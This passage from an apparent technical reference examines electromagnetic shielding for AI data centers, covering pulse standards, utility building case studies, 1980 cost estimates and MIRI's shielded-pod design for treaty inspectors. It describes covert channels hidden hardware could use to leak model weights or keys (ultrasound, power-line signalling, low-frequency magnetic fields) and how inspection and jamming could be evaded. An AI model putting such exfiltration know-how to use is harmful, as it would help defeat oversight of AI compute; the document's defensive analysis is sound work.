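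An AI training run regularly saves its progress and can resume after an interruption, so an owner concerned only about a pulse could reasonably choose Level 3, provided every cable entering the shield also has surge protection. The higher figure gives more margin and makes eavesdropping harder.

Level 4 covers a wider range of frequencies than the military standard it draws on, which stops at 1 GHz. The extra range matters for protection against portable weapons, whose signals may extend to 10 GHz, according to Smit, Easton and Bryant in *EMP Digital Substation*.

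The guidelines let the owner choose among racks, rooms and buildings. They recommend ranking systems and components by importance and protecting the most important first, which favors a small shield. *Managing for the threat from Electromagnetic Interference*, by the electrical equipment supplier ABB, similarly suggests putting only critical servers in shielded racks. That works for a bank, which may have a few critical systems among many ordinary ones. In an AI training cluster, nearly all the racks work on one job, so most are critical.

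### A public utility's building in Texas

The fullest public account of a whole-building shield is *Case Study* by ETS-Lindgren, the company that provided the shield. The building belongs to a public utility whose executives and board had asked whether the business could recover from a pulse attack. It has two stories and about 84,000 square feet (7,800 m²) of floor. The shield covers all six sides, with modular steel-clad panels for the walls and welded steel plate for the floor.

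The builders had to treat every opening in the shield. They welded the drains' stainless-steel waveguides to the floor plates because those openings would be inaccessible after construction. Waveguide vents admit air for ventilation and for the radiators of the 2.5 MW engine generators, whose exhaust leaves through heat-resistant waveguides. Fiber-optic lines have their own entries. Filters protect the 6.5 MW main power supply, the circuits that feed equipment outside the shield, and all security, fire-protection and communication lines.

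ETS-Lindgren's *EMP Solutions for Data Centers* lists filter units of up to 1,200 A, which installers wire in parallel for larger loads. A 6.5 MW supply at 480 V carries about 7,800 A in each phase, so the building would need at least seven of the largest units, each with up to four filtered lines.

ETS-Lindgren tested the shield in stages:

1. The company tested the components in a laboratory before shipping them.
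2. During assembly, crews checked fasteners, welds and grounding connections.
3. Once parts of the enclosure were ready, testers measured whether they reached the target attenuation.
4. After the surrounding construction was finished, testers measured the whole enclosure to find any damage that other trades had done.
5. An independent team from the Little Mountain Test Facility, a US government laboratory that Boeing manages, ran a modified version of the MIL-STD-188-125 test.

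Because the test was independent, this is stronger evidence than most vendors offer. But ETS-Lindgren says only that the shield met or exceeded the standard. It publishes no readings and does not explain what the testers modified. If the two floors are the same size, the building is about 62 m square, like the earlier example, where the full military test would take more than half a million readings, so a shortened test would be understandable. The company also says the shield protects against portable weapons, but a test that stops at 1 GHz cannot confirm this for higher frequencies.

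The building's location and cost are uncertain. ETS-Lindgren's account places it in Cedar Park, Texas, where the company has its headquarters, but other records suggest that it may be in Houston. *HEMP-IEMI Electromagnetic Shielding*, a portfolio from Page, the architecture firm that worked on the project, lists two large shielded control buildings for private utilities, one in Houston and one in Virginia. Smit and colleagues, two of whom worked for Houston's electric utility, CenterPoint Energy, report that the utility built a backup control center to the military standard in 2015. Tellepsen, a builder, describes a utility control center with a first phase of 83,000 square feet, almost the same size as the building in ETS-Lindgren's account. None of these sources confirms that the buildings are the same.

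Page gives an estimated construction cost of $40 million for the Houston building, or about $220 per square foot for 180,000 square feet. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2014) lists a second phase at CenterPoint's site, also designed by Page, with an estimated cost of $33 million. That phase covers a transformer vault and a new data center in an existing two-story shell. Neither estimate lists the shield's cost separately.

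The Houston shield may not cover the whole structure either. Page's *Confidential Mission Critical Control Center* describes 107,000 square feet of shielded control center, operations areas and offices, and lists a 73,000-square-foot corporate data center separately. The designers identified the functions that had to survive a pulse and put the shield around them. They also limited the number of entry points and placed the protected areas as far as possible from places where the public could bring a portable weapon.

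### Other hardened sites

The Virginia utility Dominion Energy took a similar approach. In *Testimony of David W. Roop*, Roop (2019) told a US Senate committee that the company spent three and a half years designing and building a 113,000-square-foot operations center, which opened in 2017. A space inside it for critical operations meets military specifications for pulse protection. *Henrico Planning Commission approves new Dominion facility* (Greater Richmond Partnership, 2014) gives a planned cost of $80 million for the whole building, which has many other security features.

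Vermont's transmission utility, VELCO, shielded a much smaller building of 6,900 square feet. T&D World's *New Data Center Powers a Sustainable Vermont* (2019), written by a member of VELCO's communications team, reports that the utility chose walls of conductive concrete instead of a metal enclosure inside the building. The walls are 12 inches thick and contain reinforcing bars and several layers of stainless-steel mesh. They also protect against gunfire, earthquakes and hurricanes, and VELCO expected them to need less maintenance. The article calls the building "EMP-proof" but gives no attenuation figure and mentions no shielding test.

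Commercial sites are smaller still. EMP GRID Services (2014) announced a 2,000-square-foot data center for a large insurance company, 255 feet underground in Pennsylvania. Its electrical capacity was 200 kW, less than one Vera Rubin rack can draw. The announcement describes the site as tested and certified and says it followed the military standard, but includes no measurements. It also quotes an ETS-Lindgren executive who warned that depth alone does not protect a data center, because cables to the surface can carry the pulse down.

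Prefabricated steel buildings can also serve as shielded data centers. Armag's *Shielded Facility FAQ* describes transportable units of quarter-inch steel, from about 60 to 5,000 square feet. Armag says it can engineer them to the current military standard, but it quotes a baseline of only 20 dB, no better than the upper example for an ordinary building. A buyer who wants 80 dB therefore has to specify it in the contract.

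| Site or product | Size | Power | Shielding claim | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas utility building | 84,000 sq ft | 6.5 MW supply | Meets MIL-STD-188-125 | Contractor reports an independent test, without readings |
| Dominion operations center | 113,000 sq ft, partly shielded | Not given | Military specification | Statement by the owner |
| VELCO data center | 6,900 sq ft | Two 800 kW generators | "EMP-proof" | Description of the walls |
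| Underground insurance site | 2,000 sq ft | 200 kW | Follows MIL-STD-188-125 | Seller reports testing, without readings |
| Armag modules | 60 to 5,000 sq ft | Not given | 20 dB or more, up to military standard | Maker's description |
| Metal substation building in service | Not given | Not given | None | Measured average of 30 to 40 dB |

Only the last row gives measured decibels, and that building is a metal structure with no special shielding. ABB wrote in 2013 that a couple of years earlier the United States had about 50 "EMP-proof" data centers, including large financial centers. It did not name them or say what tests they had passed.

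Military command buildings should provide better evidence, but little of it is public. According to EPRI, military officials have assured a congressional commission that their facilities are largely hardened and regularly tested, but outsiders have no measurements to check this against. Page describes a US Air Force project for a secure facility of 11,250 m² in another country. The contract for the facility and its supporting buildings is worth $1.06 billion. The firm lists "shielded compartments" as a feature but does not mention a shield around the whole building.

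Military guidance supports layered shielding. The Whole Building Design Guide (WBDG), a US reference website for construction, describes combining a reinforced concrete structure with foil or conductive paint on the interior walls and shielded cases for particular equipment. According to the guide, this in many cases costs significantly less than shielding the entire building.

### Generators and chillers inside or outside the shield

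The main reason to shield a whole building is to protect the generators and cooling plant along with the computers. An owner worried only about eavesdropping can leave them outside and put a smaller shield around the computer hall.

Generators inside the shield need a lot of air. At the 40% efficiency used earlier, a 2.5 MW engine burns 6.25 MW of fuel. If a quarter of that energy leaves through the radiator and the air warms by 30 K, the radiator needs about 43 m³ of air a second. At 5 m/s, the intake and exhaust each need nearly 9 m² of honeycomb. A 100 MW site would need 40 such engines, with about 350 m² of honeycomb for intake and the same for exhaust. Together, these would equal almost a fifth of the roof area of a 62 m square building. Putting the radiators outside the shield would remove most of that honeycomb, but they would need their own protection.

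VELCO put its two 800 kW generators in a separate building of 950 square feet with the same kind of conductive walls. This keeps the engines' heat and exhaust away from the data center. But the power cable between the buildings leaves one shield and enters another, so VELCO filtered the conductors at both. WBDG describes an alternative, shielding the whole route between a generator and the building it supplies, which leaves no gap in the shield but can be cumbersome and expensive.

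Utilities have given less attention to chillers. According to EPRI, one utility planning a backup control center listed computers, control rooms, batteries and generators as equipment that might need protection, but not chillers, although it noted that pulse protection affects the design of the ventilation and cooling. When Page assessed two existing control centers on the Atlantic coast, it found the computer and communication rooms highly vulnerable and the cooling and main power equipment somewhat less so. If the chillers stop, a control room full of ordinary computers warms slowly, but AI racks overheat within seconds.

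For a large AI site, a practical compromise would be to keep the pumps, motor drives and control electronics inside the shield and put only simple fans and metal cooling coils outside. The fans would still need filters and surge arresters where their power cables cross the wall. Moving the 5,500 m³ of air a second calculated earlier for 100 MW would take roughly 900 fans at 6 m³/s each. One drive can run a group of fans, which would reduce the number of protected lines. Someone would have to test the fans and their cables against a simulated pulse before relying on them.

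Fuel limits how long the site can run. The National Coordinating Center for Communications recommends 30 days of protected power and fuel at Level 3 and at least 30 at Level 4. A diesel generator produces about 4 kWh of electricity from a liter of fuel, so supplying 6.5 MW for 30 days takes about 1.2 million liters, and supplying 100 MW takes 18 million. Few owners of AI data centers would store that much, and the grid might be down for weeks after a nuclear pulse. A more realistic aim would be to shut down safely and keep the chips and cooling plant undamaged until power returned.

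An owner who mainly wants to preserve a trained model needs much less than a hardened building. ABB reports that tests indicate data stored on a magnetic disk is safe from a pulse, and suggests running copies of a system at several sites so that an attack on one does not stop operations. Distant copies protect well against a portable weapon, whose range ABB puts at a couple of hundred feet. A high-altitude nuclear explosion can affect an area hundreds or even thousands of miles across, so the copies would have to be much farther apart.

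### Why 80 dB is hard to keep

Welders can reach 80 dB by joining steel plates with continuous seams. WBDG warns that debris in a weld reduces its performance and that pinholes let radiation in, particularly at high frequencies. The walls of a 62 m square building 10 m high have an area of about 2,500 m². Covering them with 1.2 × 3 m panels creates nearly 3 km of joints, before counting the roof, and crews have to avoid weld faults along all of them. For the shield to provide 80 dB at 1 GHz, a single gap has to be shorter than a limit between 0.015 and 1.5 mm, depending on which of the slot formulas given earlier is used.

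Later work on the building can also damage the shield, for example if someone drills through a wall to mount a camera and runs an unfiltered cable through the hole. The National Coordinating Center for Communications estimates that a pulse can put 1,000 to 50,000 volts on an unshielded power line at an ordinary wall socket and up to 10,000 volts on a telephone line. The new cable could carry similar voltages through a wall that provides 80 dB of shielding.

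CenterPoint had these problems in mind when it turned from its control center to its substations. Smit and colleagues write that larger facilities need tests every year, rather than every seven years as in the military standard, to check that the shielding has not degraded. They also worried that people might accidentally breach a large shield. For substations, the company designed a shielded cabinet 36 inches wide, 42 inches deep and 78 inches high, which replaces 16 ordinary panels of protection equipment. Its designers claim more than 100 dB of shielding. The door contacts need cleaning twice a year and the vents need dusting, and the company planned to add sensors to measure the shielding continuously.

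The cabinet could be this small because CenterPoint first reduced the equipment inside it and moved most of the cable connections out to the substation yard, linking them to the cabinet by optical fiber. The cabinet needs neither air conditioning nor water. An AI rack of about the same size produces hundreds of kilowatts of heat, so CenterPoint's experience supports small shields for maintenance reasons but provides no evidence about cooling them at that heat load.

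Owners also cannot easily inspect every side of a building. The floor plates of the Texas building cannot be reached from below, and a leak there would be hard to find and very disruptive to repair. The best public record of how shielding ages is still from the VLA's old correlator room, which lost about 40 dB over the years. No later test of the Texas building appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it still meets the standard.

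### How these buildings compare with AI campuses

The hardened Texas building's 6.5 MW supply would run about 28 Vera Rubin racks at full power, with almost nothing left for pumps or lighting. Ordinary data centers are much larger. Page designed an unshielded campus in Garland, Texas, with five buildings of 201,000 square feet, each for 16 MW of computing. The 80 MW total is about 12 times the hardened building's supply, and AI companies now plan their largest campuses at a gigawatt or more, over 150 times that supply.

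Floor area is a smaller obstacle because AI racks are dense. At a tenth of the load density of the previous section's example room, the Texas building's 7,800 m² could hold 44 MW of computers if most of the cooling plant were elsewhere. So builders have already made a shield large enough for a substantial AI data center, but there is no public example of a shield that size with the power and coolant connections such a data center would need. At 480 V, a 100 MW supply would need about a hundred of the 1,200 A filter units, compared with seven for the Texas building.

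No AI company appears to have announced a data center with a building-wide shield. Adding one to an existing campus would be harder than designing it in from the start, because the steel has to run under the floor as well as over the roof. When the firm Page assessed existing control centers, it judged major structural changes too costly and disruptive for a 143,000-square-foot center in a dense city. It recommended building a smaller shielded control room in an unused storage area, with batteries inside the shield and filters on the incoming power. For a smaller suburban center, it recommended grounded metal cladding on the exposed walls and foil-backed wallboard in the most important rooms.

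## Cost studies and a worked comparison for one AI cluster

Owners of shielded buildings rarely publish what the shield cost, and no AI company appears to have published a price for one. Two studies give enough detail to work from: a 1980 estimate for a military building with a welded steel shield, and a May 2026 design for a light enclosure around eight AI racks.

### A welded steel building at 1979 prices

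IIT Research Institute's *Cost Assessment for Shielding of C3 Type Facilities* (1980), a study for the US Defense Nuclear Agency, estimated the cost of protecting a command and communications building against a nuclear electromagnetic pulse. The engineers assumed a one-story, windowless concrete building near Chicago, 61 m long, 18 m wide and 6 m high. The whole building drew 400 kW, about as much as three of today's AI racks, and its computer room accounted for 100 kW of that.

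The engineers planned to price shields of 30, 60 and 100 dB, using steel 0.8, 1.2 and 1.9 mm thick. Welders cannot join the two thinner sheets on a building site, and although they can join the 1.9 mm sheet, it burns through easily. The engineers estimated that using 1.9 mm sheet instead of 3 mm would save about $20,000 in steel but add about $90,000 in labor. They therefore used 3 mm steel throughout and priced only the 100 dB shield. A lower target would have saved very little, with the main exception of the shielded vault where cables enter, which a 30 dB design could omit.

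| Design | December 1979 price | In today's money |
|---|---|---|
| New building, shield on the outside | $875,000 | $3.8 million |
| New building, shield on the inside | $910,000 | $3.9 million |
| Existing building, interior walls replaced | $1,455,000 | $6.3 million |
| Existing building, interior walls kept | $1,750,000 | $7.5 million |
| New building, sheets pinned instead of welded | $340,000 | $1.5 million |

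The last column multiplies the 1979 prices by 4.3, roughly the rise in US consumer prices since then. The same building without a shield would have cost $475,000, so even the cheapest welded shield cost nearly twice as much as the building itself.

Most of the money went to welding. For a shield inside a new building, ironworkers' on-site labor made up 60% of the direct cost and shielding materials 21%. A change in steel prices would therefore affect the total cost much less than a change in welding speed.

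Existing buildings cost more to shield partly because crews would have to tear out ceilings, ducts, wiring and plumbing to reach the walls, and the engineers assumed that almost none of it could be reinstalled. Keeping the interior walls raised the cost further, because the steel then has to cover both faces of every wall. Testers also cannot check that steel in the usual way, with an antenna on each side.

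The pinned design was a late idea for avoiding the welding. A crew would overlap galvanized sheets by four inches, fire a steel pin through the joint every three inches, about 85,000 pins in all, and spray the seams with molten zinc. Nobody had measured the attenuation of a building made this way, and the engineers worried that foot traffic and heavy equipment would crack the zinc on the floor. A welded floor would have added about $100,000 to the cost.

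Later experience favors welded seams over mechanical joints in general. The US Army Corps of Engineers expects only about 50 dB from bolted shields, and *Design and Specification Process*, a chapter of its pamphlet *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) and Tempest Protection for Facilities* (1990), adds that repairs eventually make them more expensive than welded ones. These findings do not cover zinc-sprayed seams specifically, and an owner who needs only 50 dB might still find the pinned design worth trying.

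IIT Research Institute also priced 20 years of upkeep, at $142,500 in 1979 money. Doors account for $110,500 of that. Staff would inspect them weekly, clean them monthly, test them twice a year, and replace the main and cargo entrance doors every five years. Checking the shield during construction cost $30,000 for 1,000 hours of weld inspection and $11,000 for the first round of tests.

One of those tests is a simple way to find bad welds. Technicians feed a 100 kHz current across the surface of the shield and move a magnetic probe along each seam on the other side. A faulty weld disturbs the current and lets through a magnetic field, which the probe detects. The US guide specification for pulse shielding now on the WBDG website still lists both weld inspection and this seam test.

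These prices exclude design fees and the filters and surge arresters in the cable vault. For an AI building, the filters and arresters are the most important omission. A 400 kW building needs few filters, but an AI cluster may draw 40 times as much power and so need many more.

### Shielding as a share of the whole system

The National Coordinating Center for Communications expects its 30 dB level of protection to cost far less than 1% of the system's price at many sites. It estimates that the 80 dB level costs 1% to 5% of the price of a new system if the owner plans for it from the start. The center does not list the projects behind these percentages.

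A shield can cost twice as much as its building and still be a small share of the system's cost, because the system includes the equipment. AI equipment is especially expensive. In its pod study, MIRI assumes a price of $4 million per rack, so 128 racks would cost $512 million. One to five percent of that is $5 million to $26 million. Except at the bottom of that range, this is more than the 1980 study's most expensive shield would cost today.

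In *Design and Specification Process*, the Army Corps also says that shielding a whole facility is more cost-effective than shielding individual equipment in almost all cases where an owner needs pulse protection, because the owner can then freely change the equipment inside. That argument is strong for AI, where a shield may outlast several generations of racks. But the Corps was writing about military buildings, which hold many different machines, and it did not have to remove 130 kW of heat from each cabinet.

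### MIRI's sheet-metal pod

MIRI designed its pod for inspectors enforcing an international agreement, who would already be monitoring the data center's optical cables. An owner who wanted to cheat could try to send data by another path, possibly using hardware hidden inside the servers. MIRI surveyed these paths in a three-week research sprint and sketched a way to restrict them around a pod of eight racks.

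A sheet-metal enclosure about 1 mm thick surrounds the pod to block radio signals, with more sheets between the racks. Jammers inside aim noise at the racks, and an antenna behind them monitors for unauthorized transmissions. To detect signals through their own noise, the inspectors can switch the jammers off for moments too short for a hidden transmitter to exploit, or subtract the noise, since they know exactly what they sent. Ordinary radio hardware has already reduced noise by 39 dB this way.

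Sound is a second route. Earlier experiments used ultrasound to send 180,000 bits a second through 6 m of air and 17 million through 63.5 mm of steel, though the steel experiment needed carefully attached transducers. MIRI therefore leaves air between the racks and puts vibration mounts under them. To stop sound from travelling through the cooling water, it proposes letting the water fall through air inside a plastic tank. An open tank in the loop that feeds the cold plates could contaminate their narrow channels, so it would probably have to go on the building side of the heat exchanger.

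Power cables are harder to close off. Commercial TEMPEST filters typically pass signals up to some thousands of hertz along with the supply current. MIRI calculates that a cable with 10 kHz of open bandwidth could carry 10,000 bits a second if the signal were as strong as the noise, and about 66,000 if it were 20 dB stronger. The pod's 64 power cables could therefore carry between 640,000 and 4.3 million bits a second in total. The design adds noise to each cable to reduce its capacity to tens of bits a second.

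MIRI estimates that all these parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per pod, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the eight racks. The 68 m² of steel panels weigh about 530 kg and contain only $310 to $445 worth of metal. Filters probably account for most of the cost. Manufacturers build them to order, largely by hand, and MIRI could not establish what mass production would cost. It reached the low end of the range by adding up the prices of a filter's components and doubling the total to cover assembly and testing.

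The estimate assumes worldwide production volumes, excludes guards and inspections, and does not apply to every pod. To stop hidden signals in the optical cables, inspectors would convert the light to electricity and back at the edge of the enclosure. This is cheap for a pod that only answers users, but a training pod has hundreds of links, and they would need transceivers that MIRI prices at a single-digit percentage of the servers' cost. Even at 1%, the transceivers for eight racks would cost $320,000, twice the top estimate for everything else.

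Nobody has built the enclosure, and MIRI gives no attenuation figure for it. MIRI considers the 100 dB required by NSA 94-106 difficult to reach for AI racks because of their airflow, power cables and many fibers. The design's bent conduits for air and cables block light and ultrasound well, but radio waves short enough to travel along a bare metal duct will mostly follow it around a corner. The honeycomb that MIRI adds would therefore have to provide the attenuation at gigahertz frequencies. MIRI expects governments to build a prototype and attack it before relying on the design.

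### When less than 100 dB is enough

MIRI argues that a shield only has to make leakage slow, and that this takes far less than stopping it. When a signal is much weaker than the noise, the Shannon–Hartley formula gives a maximum data rate of about

C ≈ 1.44 B × S/N,

where B is the bandwidth and S/N the ratio of signal power to noise power.

MIRI's target of 1,000 bits a second over 1 GHz therefore needs a signal-to-noise ratio of −62 dB, and every further 10 dB drop in the ratio cuts the rate to a tenth. A wider band does not help the sender at ratios this low, because it lets in proportionally more noise.

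The 62 dB is a signal-to-noise ratio, and the attenuation needed to reach it depends on the transmitter and the distance. Suppose a hidden device radiates 1 milliwatt near 1 GHz and a listener stands 10 m away with a simple antenna. Distance weakens the signal by about 52 dB, leaving it 32 dB above the thermal noise in the band. The shield would have to supply about 93 dB, close to what the NSA requires, to hold the leak to 1,000 bits a second. If the listener can come no closer than 1 km, 53 dB is enough. It is also enough at 10 m if the emission is 10,000 times weaker. Replacing the simple antenna with a 3 m dish would add about 25 dB to each shielding requirement.

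An owner with ordinary equipment and a wide guarded site could therefore justify a shield of 50 to 80 dB. This is relevant to the SL5 draft's open question of whether racks need the full NSA figure. Filter makers already distinguish between buildings and single pieces of equipment. Currie gives the industry benchmark as 100 dB from 10 kHz to 10 GHz for a building's main supply, and 60 dB from 100 kHz to 1 GHz for a single piece of equipment.

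MIRI relies on jamming for part of the reduction in signal-to-noise ratio, but whether the shield also lowers that ratio depends on where the receiver is. MIRI's formula assumes the shield weakens the signal but not the noise. That is correct for a receiver hidden in the next rack, where metal separates it from the sender but not from the jammer. A listener outside the pod receives both the signal and the noise through the enclosure, so the shield weakens both equally and their ratio stays the same. To keep a 1 milliwatt signal 62 dB below the noise by jamming alone, the jammers would have to radiate about 1.6 kW.

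A second jammer outside the enclosure would solve this, but it would also interfere with legitimate radio users, which the enclosure was partly meant to prevent. One jammer would also not be enough against a listener with several antennas, who can suppress noise from a single point.

### Weights, keys and thieves who accept being caught

Keeping the leak rate low protects large files. MIRI calculates that copying a model with 70 billion one-byte weights at 5,000 bits a second would take more than three years, and leading models are larger. The limit on the leak rate has to apply to the whole site, because 16 pods that each leak 1,000 bits a second, and each send a different part of the file, would leak the same model in about 13 months. Without added noise on the power cables, a single pod leaking at MIRI's upper figure of 4.3 million bits a second could send the model in 36 hours.

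A 256-bit encryption key, by contrast, can leak in a quarter of a second at 1,000 bits a second. Holding a channel below 256 bits a year would take 81 dB on top of the 62 dB. MIRI sets aside magnetic signals at very low frequencies because they carry data so slowly, but it cites an experiment in which a computer sent 40 bits a second through a Faraday cage to a receiver 1.5 m away. At that rate, a key would leak in about six seconds. Other valuable secrets are also short. A page of notes on a training method, for example, is about 24,000 bits.

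Radio shielding alone is therefore a weak defense for a key if a thief controls the machine that holds it. The owner has to keep keys in hardware that does not release them to the rest of the machine, and replace them often enough that an old key is useless.

Shielding helps much more against accidental key leaks than against deliberate transmission. The formula gives the most that a carefully designed transmitter could send, and a chip's own emissions carry far less information. Attackers therefore need many recordings to recover a key, and by the earlier estimate a 60 dB shield multiplies that number by a million.

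MIRI also assumes the opponent is a government that wants to cheat on an agreement but will stop if it is likely to be caught. Against such an opponent, sensors and surprise inspections are nearly as good as metal shielding. A spy agency stealing a model's weights would not be deterred in this way, because it keeps the weights even if the owner discovers the leak a day later.

Random inspections are weaker than they may appear, even against a cautious cheat. If a fraction p of the racks contains hidden hardware and inspectors take apart n racks, the chance of finding at least one compromised rack is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, assuming inspectors never miss hidden hardware in a rack they take apart. Ten teardowns have a 95% chance of finding one only if at least about a quarter of the racks are compromised. If one rack in a hundred is compromised, the chance is under 10%. Destroying ten racks would cost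 $40 million at MIRI's price.

An owner guarding its own model has an advantage over MIRI's inspectors because it chooses the suppliers, controls the building and can search its machines at any time.

### Four ways to shield 128 racks

Suppose an owner wants to shield 128 racks of 130 kW each, a load of about 17 MW. The figures in the table are this reference's own estimates, since no published source compares the four placements for one cluster. They depend on these assumptions:

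- Each rack sends about 118 kW into warm water and the rest into air, which a separate cold-water loop cools inside the shield.
- A rack shield measures 0.7 × 1.3 × 2.4 m, with doors at the front and back.
- A pod shield is a small room of 6 × 4 × 3 m around a row of eight racks. It has aisles on both sides, a staff door and an equipment door.
- The hall measures 32 × 16 m and is 4 m high. It has five doors: a pair at the staff entrance, a pair at the cargo entrance, and an emergency exit.
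- The building is 62 m square and 10 m high, about the footprint of the shielded Texas utility building. It has ten doors and also holds eight generators of 2.5 MW, the pumps and the switchgear.
- Power arrives at 415 V on three phases and a neutral, with no spare feeds. Racks for networking and management are left out.

| | Rack | Pod | Hall | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate shields | 128 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
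| Metal area | 1,460 m² | 1,730 m² | 1,410 m² | 10,200 m² |
| Doors | 256 | 32 | 5 | 10 |
| Power feeds to filter | 128 (512 lines of 181 A) | 16 (64 lines of 1,450 A) | 6 (24 lines of 3,860 A) | 8 (32 lines of 3,480 A), plus about 15 feeds to outdoor fans |
| Coolant pipes through the shield | 512 | 64 | 10 | 10, plus air, exhaust and coolant for the generators |
| Access for repair | Technician opens the rack's shield | Technician enters and shuts the door | Technician enters through two doors | Technician enters through two doors |
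| Racks exposed if one door fails | 1 | 8 | 128 at the emergency exit, none at a pair if the other door stays shut | Same as the hall |
| Door upkeep per year | 11,700 hours | 1,460 hours | 230 hours | 460 hours |
| Rough cost without power filters | At least $2.8 million | About $2.1 million if welded | $1.7 million | $12 million |

The hall needs slightly less metal than 128 separate cabinets, and the building needs about seven times as much as the hall. The number of doors varies far more. IIT Research Institute's allowances for inspecting, cleaning and testing total about 46 hours per door a year. At that rate, the rack doors would occupy six full-time workers, while the hall's five doors would take one person about six weeks a year. Staff rarely open the rack doors, so they should need less cleaning than the allowance provides. The Army Corps wants shielded doors to last 50,000 openings,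 which a hall door opened 100 times a day would reach in 500 days.

**Power and coolant.** The rack column assumes each rack takes one large feed and divides it inside the cabinet. If every power shelf keeps its own feed, as in racks sold today, the cluster has 1,024 feeds and 4,096 lines to filter. MIRI's pod also filters each of its 64 cables separately, so 16 pods also have 1,024 feeds.

Filters of both the right size and the right type for the hall may be hard to buy. ETS-Lindgren's *EMP Commercial and Defense Non-TEMPEST Powerline Filters* (2026) covers filters up to 1,200 A that meet the military pulse standard. The hall would need 20 of them in parallel on each conductor, 80 in all, and the company does not offer them for preventing information leaks. Currie's TEMPEST filters go up to 4,800 A, so one per line is enough. With only six feeds, one failed filter would cut off about 21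 racks, whereas a failed filter on a rack shield stops one rack.

Larger shields also have the advantage that fewer fibers cross them. At the 1,150 fibers per rack estimated earlier, about 147,000 have to leave the 128 rack shields, while nearly all of them stay inside a hall shield.

**A failed door.** If each door has a 1% chance of leaking undetected at any moment, the chance that at least one rack is exposed is 92% with rack shields, 28% with pod shields and about 1% with a hall shield. Nearly all of the hall's risk comes from the emergency exit, because paired doors expose the hall only if both fail at once. The average number of exposed racks differs less between the options. It is 2.6 with either rack or pod shields and about 1.3 with a hall shield.

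For protecting secrets, the chance that any rack is exposed matters more than the average exposure, because one rack may be enough. MIRI notes that a modern rack has enough memory for more than two copies of the largest models. For pulse protection, the average matters more, since losing one rack in 128 means a repair bill, while losing all of them ends the computation. The 1% figure is only an illustration, and a busy hall door probably fails more often than a rack door that stays shut for weeks.

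The hall and building cost estimates are based on the 1980 study's welded shield, which costs about $1,200 per square meter of steel surface in today's money, including doors and pipe fittings. At that rate, each pod would cost about $130,000. MIRI's lighter pod would cost $35,000 to $150,000 with its filters, or $0.6 million to $2.4 million for all 16, but its attenuation is unknown. A 24 m² pod is also within the size range of demountable shielded rooms, so a builder could order something close to a standard product. WBDG hosts a US guide specification for these rooms, which covers rooms up to 50 m².

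No public price exists for a shielded cabinet that can hold a 130 kW rack. The table's minimum covers only the doors. IIT Research Institute estimated $2,500 for each hinged door, installed, which is about $10,750 in today's money, or $2.8 million for 256 doors. Making thousands of identical cabinets in a factory would lower the price, but each cabinet would still need its own pipe fittings, filters and acceptance test.

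Filter prices are the largest unknown in every column. If MIRI's top estimate of $150,000 per pod were spent entirely on filters, protecting each of the 64 cables would cost about $2,300, or $2.4 million for the cluster. If filter prices depend on power rather than the number of filters, that total would be about the same at every placement. Shielding the hall would then cost at most about $4 million, or 0.8% of the racks' price, and shielding the building $12 million to $15 million, or up to about 3%. The building's percentage is within the 1% to 5% range that the National Coordinating Center for Communications expects at 80 dB.

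At these prices, shutting down racks to install a shield can cost more than the shield itself. If the owner writes off $512 million of racks over five years, the cluster costs about $280,000 a day whether or not it runs. Shutting down a working hall for a month while crews weld a shield around it would therefore waste about $8.4 million of computing time, five times the price of the shield. Pod enclosures waste less computing time in an existing hall because the owner can shut down one pod at a time.

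Rack shields cause downtime one rack at a time. Stopping each rack for the two hours of monthly repairs assumed earlier would cost the cluster about $280,000 a year. Inside a pod or hall shield, technicians can replace a tray with the shield closed and the other trays running.

Newer, denser racks improve the case for small shields. The same 17 MW would supply 73 Vera Rubin racks at 227 kW each, cutting the number of rack doors from 256 to 146. Rubin racks also need no separate loop to cool the air, so the number of coolant pipes falls from 512 to 146. At the 600 kW per rack planned for NVIDIA's Kyber design, 28 racks would use all the power, and their shields would have 56 doors. The hall would still need five doors and six feeds.
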